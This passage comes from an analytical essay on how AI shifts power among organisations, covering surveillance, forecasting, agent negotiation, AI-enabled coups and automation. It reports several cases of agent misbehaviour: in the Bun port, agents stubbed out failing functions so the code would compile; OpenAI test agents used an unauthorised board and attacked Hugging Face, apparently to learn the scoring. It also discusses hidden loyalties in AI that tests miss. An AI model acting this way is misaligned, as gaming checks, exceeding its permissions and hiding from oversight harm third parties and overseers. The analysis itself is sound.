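Officials also distort records. They have a reason to leave out incidents when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a 2022 case in Henan province, where bank customers wanted to protest after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have mistaken a bank run for a health risk.

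More information can also slow an organisation down. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of them, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. If an officer needs twenty minutes to check each alert, a single scan creates about two years of work for that officer. Human review then limits the speed of the whole process, as it did in software development.

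A more accurate system could change this arithmetic, though Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the system would flag about 100 innocent people, whom one officer could check in a week. But it is doubtful that any system could reach that rate for something as vague as disloyalty, because there are few confirmed cases to learn from and people keep adapting. Confirming the identity of someone whose photograph is already on file is much easier, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can do this well. Some of the police uses behind the Chinese results, such as tracking known suspects, are closer to this easier task.

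### How AI can feed an autocrat's errors

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) go further and argue that AI can leave an autocrat worse informed. In a democracy, leaders learn from votes and open criticism when a policy has failed. Autocrats suppress much of this feedback and then have to guess whether their policies are working. Machine learning seems to offer them a way to find out what people think without letting people speak freely.

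But the system learns from what people dare to write and what officials dare to report, so its results tend to repeat what the regime already believes. The ruler takes them as confirmation and acts on them. People then adjust what they say to the new policy, and the system learns from that too. Those at the top are largely unable to see the bias, especially if they rely on the same systems to decide what reaches them. Farrell and colleagues think democracies are vulnerable too, since AI can spread disinformation and turn prejudices hidden in data into confident claims.

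They present a mechanism but do not measure whether autocracies that use more AI make worse decisions. Rulers can also become misinformed without AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, models how repression gives a dictator more to lose. In the model, the dictator then values loyalty over competence, which makes him more likely to choose the wrong policy. AI might even help such a ruler stay informed, because camera footage and payment records can reach the capital without a local official editing them first.

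How much AI helps a ruler depends on what the ruler wants to know. A camera can record where a frightened person went, but her public posts are a poor guide to what she thinks. A government may therefore become better at finding protesters and worse at understanding why they protest. If so, Farrell and colleagues and Beraja and colleagues could both be right about the same country. A ruler who mainly wants to stay in office might manage for years by finding protesters, while the policies that people resent get worse.

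### What only the holder of the data can see

Anyone who uses a public model can read faster, so an early adopter's advantage in reading public material lasts only until others start using the same tools. A local newspaper can transcribe council meetings, and a small charity can search thousands of pages of public accounts. Beraja and colleagues did something similar when they labelled 13,000 software products by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. Outsiders could study how Chinese police forces buy surveillance because the government had published its contracts.

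Only the organisation that holds private records can make the gains that depend on them. A competitor can buy a model as good as the one Anthropic used to summarise conversations, but it can't buy the conversations. Anthropic can analyse them to answer new questions and track how use changes from week to week, within the limits of its privacy rules and contracts. Outsiders can download the figures it publishes in the Economic Index, which cover the questions Anthropic chose to ask. A regulator that needs a different breakdown has to get it from the company.

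Such exclusivity isn't absolute, since courts can order disclosure and data can leak. The campaign group HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* reports that an unsecured police database revealed how Chinese police can combine facial recognition with personal data to monitor foreigners. But where records remain private, being able to read them cheaply with AI favours organisations that have already collected a lot of them. A tax authority with thirty years of archived letters can learn far more from an AI subscription than a campaign group founded last spring, even if both pay the same price.

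## Deciding: better analysis, better bargains and new dependence

AI can help an organisation decide what to do with the extra information it has. It can speed up analysis, so that a manager gets an answer weeks sooner, and improve judgement, so that the answer is right more often. It can also give the organisation an advantage over an opponent, such as a supplier in a negotiation, a trader on the other side of a bet, or a campaign competing for the same voters.

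Faster or better analysis affects power only when somebody else loses by being slower or wrong. If every hospital plans its beds faster and more accurately, patients are better off and no hospital gains power over another. A better bargain affects power directly, because one side gains what the other loses.

### Forecasting against skilled people

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person whose probability estimates of future events have been exceptionally accurate.

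Until recently, skilled people were clearly better than AI at forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots trailed professional forecasters in four quarterly comparisons in a row, by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that the professionals were still ahead in February 2026 and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027.

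It may have happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie between AI models and superforecasters on the institute's own continuously updated test. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

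Both results have weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. Some of ForecastBench's questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price with each one. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, so a system could do well on these questions by repeating it. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world.

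Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. A minister choosing between two policies wants to know what would happen under each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on them.

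The gain in speed is much less disputed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of the writer's research in half an hour, although its judgement is generally worse than a person's. The Hindustan Times article says a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

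Good forecasts should spread quickly because they are cheap to produce. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. An organisation that forecasts better than its rivals may therefore soon lose that advantage.

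Six months is a long time in a financial market, though. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and the money came from traders who bet the other way. This one result is weak evidence of what a typical user would earn, because bots that lose money rarely get press coverage. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes the other founder as saying that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy such systems. He expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary traders without expensive tools.

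### A market run by agents

Bargaining gives a more direct test of advantage over an opponent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell. An AI agent with a budget of $100 then traded for each person in the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers brought in the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls.

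Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because this assignment was random, differences in people's belongings or tastes are unlikely to explain the results.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

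The volunteers then rated how fair each deal was, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus deals and 11 preferred the Haiku deals, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

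That conclusion is less certain than the price differences. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, and the sample may have been too small to confirm a real difference. Complaints in opposite directions can also average out to a score near 4. Nobody lost money through having Haiku, because the deals that people honoured came from a market where everyone had Opus.

The evidence for the price differences is also limited. Anthropic notes that the differences may be overstated if Opus agents found better opportunities to trade. The participants were volunteers who work for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and half the items sold for $12 or less. A purchasing department would examine a multimillion-dollar contract much more closely, but it still wouldn't know what price a different agent would have obtained.

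### When the stronger model doesn't win

Larger simulations support the basic result but complicate it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. A weak model paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong one when buying from a strong seller, and received 7 to 14 per cent less when selling to a strong buyer. The weak seller's profit fell by a larger percentage than the price did, because its costs stayed the same.

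The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5. If this holds in real markets, a shopper gains little by upgrading her agent, while a small shop with a poor agent could lose a lot to customers with good ones.

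Some of the losses came from mistakes. Several buyer agents revealed a generous budget early, and the seller's agent then quoted a price close to it, sometimes above the retail price. Most of the weak models in the study are now very old, so businesses today may face smaller gaps and fewer such mistakes.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer. The two had to agree on a quantity and a payment within ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 52.3 per cent of the joint profit when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent when it bought from GPT-5.2.

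Across companies, Liang and Xu found that a model's rank did not determine who gained. Each of the three flagship models bargained against the other two. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67 per cent of the profit as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took just 27 per cent as a seller. Liang and Xu infer that each provider's models have their own bargaining profile, which can outweigh capability. But they rank models by their place in each company's range, and the three flagships may not be equally capable, so capability could explain some of the difference between providers.

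Capability mattered more for avoiding bad contracts. The lowest tier of models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the flagships. An organisation might therefore gain more from replacing a poor agent than from buying the best one.

The strongest influence on the division of profit was patience, which the researchers set in the agents' instructions. They gave each side a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A profit π agreed in round *t* then counts as

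δ^(*t*−1) × π.

A profit of $100 agreed in the third round counts as $81 to an agent with δ = 0.9 but only $16 to one with δ = 0.4, so the impatient agent has good reason to accept a worse offer now. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers with δ = 0.9 facing sellers with δ = 0.4 got about 71 per cent of the profit. When the two values were swapped, buyers got about 40 per cent. Bargaining theory predicts a wider gap, with buyers getting roughly 91 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second.

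Four features of Liang and Xu's design together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. The agents also knew each other's discount factors for certain, whereas a supplier in a real negotiation may not believe a buyer who claims to be able to wait.

Organisations that have built AI into their work could still gain an advantage by configuring their agents better. Walmart, for example, already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A buyer on that scale can try different models and instructions and keep what works, while a supplier that negotiates with Walmart once a year has far fewer negotiations to learn from.

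### Availability, quality and quantity

Project Deal gave each participant one agent. Real organisations will differ in more than the model they use, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences into three dimensions.

Availability means whether someone can get and use an agent. The agent must be on sale, legal and affordable, and work in a language the person speaks. Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the databases and tools it can use, and its disposition, such as how readily it makes concessions. Quantity is the number of agents that someone can run. A large buyer could send an agent to each of 500 suppliers and compare the replies in one morning, which a firm with one agent could not do.

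These dimensions can partly make up for one another. Several weaker agents may outperform one stronger agent, especially if they use different models or tools. Each extra copy of the same agent helps less, because the copies produce much the same work. As with other AI systems, the benefit also depends on absorption. Sharp and colleagues' framework is mostly conceptual and doesn't establish how large these differences will become.

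Agents could also reduce inequality. In Project Deal, sellers with Opus agents got $24.18 on average from buyers with Haiku agents, but $18.63 from buyers with Opus agents. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different items, but it suggests that a buyer with an equally good agent loses much less. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from lawyers and brokers. Such an agent could compare terms, challenge unfair charges or coordinate complaints with other customers.

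Online platforms can prevent much of this by blocking their customers' agents. Many platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service, and American law gives them wide freedom to enforce such rules. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from both the platform and its user. Under that standard, a platform could bargain through its own agents while blocking its customers' agents. Platforms also have legitimate reasons to restrict automated traffic, such as preventing it from overloading their servers.

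### Depending on the system that prepares the decision

The main objection is that those who use AI to make decisions may come to depend on its supplier. The supplier can change the model, raise the price or influence what the system recommends. When the customer is a government, this dependence may give the supplier political influence. An early adopter could therefore outbargain its rivals and still lose some control over its own decisions.

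In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses Chinese history to make a version of this objection. Emperors had the final say but could not read everything that reached the court. Under the Tang dynasty, the officials who carried messages to the emperor came to decide which reports he saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject the draft, but there were so many documents that he usually accepted it.

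Niu argues that AI systems that search files, rank documents and write recommendations now do similar work. An official can approve a polished draft in a minute, but checking it might mean reading the whole file. The official keeps the authority to decide, but much of the capacity to do so moves to the system that prepared the draft.

The analogy shows how control could shift without anybody seizing it. But Niu's "chancellor" is a layer of software and procedures, and an organisation may run that layer itself. The supplier gains control only to the extent that it chooses the rankings and defaults, or can withdraw a service that the customer can't replace. An organisation that can switch between suppliers is in a stronger position than an emperor with one secretariat.

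One of Niu's modern examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to pick out possible fraud. Case officers could in theory review individual files, but families marked as high-risk found the label almost impossible to overcome. The case is good evidence that officials defer to automated systems, but weaker evidence of dependence on a supplier, because officials might defer in the same way to software their own colleagues had written.

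Niu also runs a statistical test, using data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu tests whether a country's score for online government services is related to the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. The model allows for fixed differences between countries and for a general trend over time.

| Outcome | Coefficient on online services (standard error) | Observations | Countries |
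|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 | 10 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 | 6 |
| Rate of incidents | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 | 10 |

The online services score runs from 0 to 1. In the linear model, a 0.1 rise in the score is associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident, but this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimate from the logit model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, is just significant at the 5 per cent level, but the model has to exclude the four countries where incidents were recorded either every year or never. The rate of incidents shows no clear relationship with online services.

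This is very weak evidence. Standard errors are unreliable with so few countries, and the United Nations publishes the score only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than 80 observations would suggest. More importantly, the test does not measure dependence, because it does not record whether officials used AI, followed its advice or could have changed supplier. A country might have fewer recorded incidents because its government prevents them or handles them quietly, or because journalists report fewer of them. Niu calls the test a plausibility probe and accepts that it cannot distinguish an administration that prevents incidents from one that does not disclose them.

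Project Deal may be more informative about dependence than about markets, which Anthropic designed it to study. Its volunteers had little sign that another model would have got them better prices until the same market was run twice. A company that relies on a single supplier's agent to bargain for it is in much the same position, and might not notice if the agent got worse.

An organisation with enough skill can test two models on the same negotiations, as Anthropic did. It can also adopt Niu's proposal that systems list the documents they found but left out, so that a reviewer can look for patterns in the omissions. An organisation that checks everything loses much of the speed it bought AI for. Niu expects competing firms to skip such checks unless regulators or public purchasers require them.

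## Acting: getting things done with fewer people

Carrying out large projects has usually taken many people. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million people to run. Leaders have to pay these people and convince them that the work is at least acceptable. If AI agents take over much of the work, leaders will have fewer people to convince.

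### Staff as a check on leaders

The political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that no ruler can collect taxes, run the railways and arrest opponents alone, and that a ruler's power therefore lasts only while enough people keep doing these things. In March 1920, for example, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up within days.

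A single official can sometimes block an abuse of power by declining to act. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of hundreds of people connected with Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe and did not investigate.

Staff can also resign. About a dozen Google employees did so in 2018 over a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and thousands more signed a letter of protest. Google let the contract lapse. Other staff leak information, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he gave newspapers the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Staff can also work slowly, which is hard to punish because it is hard to prove.

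A large workforce doesn't always restrain its leaders, though. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were building, so they could not object to it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did know, and left in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but the project continued. Staff can also use their leverage on a leader's behalf. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he soon returned.

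The number of people matters most for leaks, because one person is enough. If *n* people know about a plan, and each would independently expose it with probability *q*, the probability that somebody does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1 per cent, this comes to about 63 per cent for 100 people and about 5 per cent for five. These figures are only illustrative, since colleagues influence one another. A leader who needs five people can also pick the five most loyal, so 5 per cent is probably too high.

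### How agents could weaken the check

If the tax service in Walters's day had used AI agents to choose whom to investigate and to open the files, whoever configured the agents could have added the names on the list without any inspector's agreement. The agents might have refused, because developers train models to decline some harmful requests. Every copy of a model has the same training, so if one copy refused, most of the others probably would too. But a model's refusals, unlike an inspector's, are decided by its developer, and an organisation that trains or modifies its own models can decide them itself.

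A resignation hurts an employer because finding and training a replacement takes time. An AI agent can't resign, and the employer can start another copy within minutes. Agents also weaken the remaining staff's threats to resign, since the employer can give their work to agents if they leave.

A resignation can still serve as a public warning, even if the organisation can replace the person who leaves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 added to public anxiety about AI. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning depended on his having been an insider, and an organisation run mostly by agents has fewer insiders.

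Having fewer insiders also makes leaks less likely. But agents can leave detailed logs of their actions, and an auditor, a court or one remaining employee might learn more from the logs than from any witness. So whether agents make an organisation more secretive depends a good deal on who is allowed to read the logs.

As far as anyone has shown, AI agents don't work slowly because they disapprove of a policy. They sometimes do a job badly, but a manager can run it again or try another model, which is harder to do with reluctant staff. An organisation can weaken all these checks without automating everything, because a leader who needs twenty willing people instead of two hundred can be much more selective about whom to ask.

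### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to coups in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, April 2025). They observe that people who seize power illegally have needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, and that this need has helped protect established democracies. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, and it might serve one person instead of the law. If so, a very small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup in an established democracy.

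They describe three ways AI could make this possible. A political or military leader could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. The heads of an AI project could build into its systems a loyalty to themselves that tests fail to detect. Or a few insiders could have exclusive use of AI that far surpasses everyone else's in fields such as strategy, persuasion and cyber operations. 80,000 Hours adds that systems with secret loyalties might pass those loyalties on to later generations of AI.

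To counter these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties so that nobody has exclusive use. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Some of these measures would restore checks that staff used to provide. For example, an AI system could refuse unlawful orders, as Walters did.

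The most uncertain premise is that AI could replace soldiers and officials, because no existing system comes close to replacing an army. 80,000 Hours admits that such scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes that militaries will be cautious, but fears that competition between great powers could rush them. It adds that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. In that case, AI would have to replace only a small force, but everyone else would still have to stand aside.

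A weakness of the safeguards is that they mostly restrain the people who would have to adopt them. 80,000 Hours warns that leaders who want more power might remove the limits that others put in place.

Most early adopters will never attempt a coup, but whenever a company or ministry automates the jobs of people who would have objected to an ordinary decision, it also gains some freedom to act without their cooperation.

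### Porting Bun in eleven days

The clearest recent example of how much one person can do with agents comes from software. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash.

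Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each kind of Zig code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he set up loops of agents to translate the rest. In each loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

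The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the translated code worked yet. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then started on the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, eleven days after the start, every test passed and Sumner adopted the new version as the basis for further work.

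The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for developers. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If he is right, the agents cut the human work roughly a hundredfold, from three person-years to eleven days of one engineer's time. He adds that he would never have spent the year, so without the agents he would have dropped the project.

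Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and nobody has checked his estimate by doing the work by hand. He also used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released, so his competitors did not have it. Porting a program suits agents unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do, and Bun's tests make more than a million checks. Few jobs in a ministry or a bank have a comparable specification or set of tests.

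The result seems to hold up in use. Sumner reports 19 new faults, all since fixed, and says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code.

Going from three engineers to one hardly changes how many people could refuse an order. It would matter more if large organisations could make similar reductions in staff. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is heading towards this scenario, but the Bun port is far from showing that a whole company can work like this.

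### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that this R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person involved). At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes Claude as "leading" the work at this level.

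Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at AL5 a system would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it without human involvement. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

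Anthropic calls the index a prototype and notes that its own models made the ratings. The models might overrate the AI's share of a task. The index also drew on internal records such as Slack messages, which may leave out what engineers worked out in their heads or in conversation. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a consistent bias could exaggerate the rise but would not create one. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might allow them to check the figures.

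The index also doesn't measure speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. That is far below the hundredfold saving Sumner claims for one project. Bottlenecks in the work that AI doesn't speed up may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's evidence on its own use of AI has had gaps before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February risk report, recommended that the company survey more of its staff and offer them more detailed answer options.

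### Supervision and approval

One objection is that people still supervise the agents and approve their work. For most of the eleven days, Sumner monitored the agents, read their output for errors and changed their instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. As long as that is true, a company with thousands of agents will need a good number of skilled people and can't easily do without them.

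But people see very little of what the agents do. An automated monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform before it happens. In August, it blocked more than 20,000 out of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

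Supervisors also tend to look for mistakes, which the leader wants them to find, whereas Walters blocked something the leader wanted done. One engineer who approves a million lines of code may catch many errors, but no one else is in a position to refuse. Human approval restrains a leader only if the people who approve the work know what it is for and can say no without losing their jobs.

### Physical work, law and trust

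Many of Amazon's 1.5 million employees pack and deliver parcels, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran its plants. Agents that work through a computer can't replace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will speed up fields such as mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Organisations that depend on physical work will need many people for longer.

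Laws and official schedules can also slow things down. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US medicines regulator has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. The regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Some acts are also legally valid only if a particular person performs them. For example, a warrant needs a judge's signature. Customers and business partners often want a person they can hold responsible if something goes wrong.

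These limits are strong where an organisation needs police on the streets or vans on the road, but much weaker for clerical work such as analysing data, drafting proposals and answering consultations. Most of the work of influencing rules is clerical work of this kind.

Slow procedures may even help an organisation that can act without permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century with the same technological change but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had less time to understand each development before having to respond. A regulator is in a similar position if it works at its old pace while the companies it supervises speed up.

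### When agents don't follow instructions

Agents also do things their owners don't want. Early in the Bun port, agents that shared one copy of the code interfered with each other's unfinished work, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. He isolated the tests by limiting the memory and processing power they could use, but the machine still crashed several times. He noticed these problems and solved them within days.

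OpenAI had a much more serious failure in July 2026. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

After an independent investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

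Hugging Face was a victim of the attack, but the attack was not an exercise of OpenAI's power, because OpenAI did not want this outcome and for several days did not know that it was responsible. Similarly, a farmer whose bull breaks through a neighbour's fence causes damage without exercising power over the neighbour.

Such agents could still be useful to their owner despite the incident. Agents that can break into a company's systems without instructions might also do so when instructed, and they may perform most of their ordinary tasks as asked. Their capacity counts as the owner's power to the extent that the owner can direct and stop them. Unreliable agents are worth less because the owner has to supervise them and pay for the damage, but they may be worth a great deal even so.

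Agents' unreliability is also a poor substitute for staff who object. Walters refused an order because it was improper, whereas an unreliable agent may ignore a reasonable one. This accidental limit on leaders will shrink as developers make agents more obedient. Training agents to refuse unlawful orders, in line with the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose, would replace it with a more useful one.

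Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep people involved. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out and could not easily use people to control it. AI systems with aims of their own could then very easily take power. But someone reckless enough to attempt a coup may not take this danger seriously enough to be deterred.

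Losing control of agents can set a developer back even if it doesn't lead to a coup. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some model training after discovering the Hugging Face attack, and so lost time in its race with other developers.

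## Does an early lead grow or fade?

OpenAI lost time when it paused, and time is one way to measure a lead. If a follower is four months behind, it will be able to do in four months what the leader can do today. Another way is to compare their capacity, meaning how much each can do at the same moment. The third premise, that an early adopter's lead lasts long enough to matter, depends on both measures, and one can change while the other stays the same. A follower may stay exactly four months behind for years while the leader goes from doing twice as much as the follower to doing ten times as much.

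### Months behind and times as capable

Suppose capacity doubles every *D* months for everyone, and a follower is *L* months behind. The leader then has

2^(*L*/*D*)

times the follower's capacity. If *L* and *D* are both four months, the ratio is 2. If the follower is twelve months behind, the ratio is 8. As long as *L* and *D* stay the same, the ratio does too, however much both organisations improve.

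Faster growth raises the ratio even if the follower's lag stays the same. When *D* drops from four months to two, a four-month lag means a ratio of 4 instead of 2. The follower would have to halve its lag to two months to bring the ratio back to 2.

A follower can also catch up gradually. If it starts twelve months behind, *D* is four months, and it closes a quarter of the remaining lag each year, the ratio falls from 8 to about 4.8 after one year, 3.2 after two and just under 2 after four.

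Some tasks have a ceiling, which makes extra capacity less useful. Reading a fixed archive is one example, because the archive contains a limited amount of information. If the usefulness of capacity *x* is *x*/(1 + *x*), which can never exceed 1, organisations with capacities of 2 and 1 get 0.67 and 0.50. After both have grown a hundredfold, they get 0.995 and 0.990. The leader still has twice the capacity but gains almost nothing from the extra.

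This model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *D* for an organisation. METR and others have estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024, but this is not a doubling time for organisational capacity. A ministry whose AI can handle tasks twice as long does not settle twice as many cases, for the same reason that software developers with AI wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software.

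### From capacity to a share of the prize

Twice the capacity doesn't necessarily bring twice the reward. Economists often describe competitions with a contest function, a formula associated with Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If the leader has capacity *A* and its rival has capacity *B*, the leader's share is

*A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*).

The share can be part of something divisible, such as a market, or the probability of winning something indivisible, such as a contract. The exponent *m* measures how strongly the contest rewards greater capacity. At *m* = 0, capacity makes no difference. A leader with twice its rival's capacity gets two-thirds of the prize if *m* = 1 and eight-ninths if *m* = 3.

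| Lag *L* (months) | Doubling time *D* (months) | Ratio of capacities | Leader's share, *m* = 1 | Leader's share, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1.26 | 56% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 59% | 74% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 98% |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 89% | 99.8% |

Putting the first formula into the second shows that the share depends only on *mL*/*D*, so tripling *m* helps the leader as much as tripling the follower's lag.

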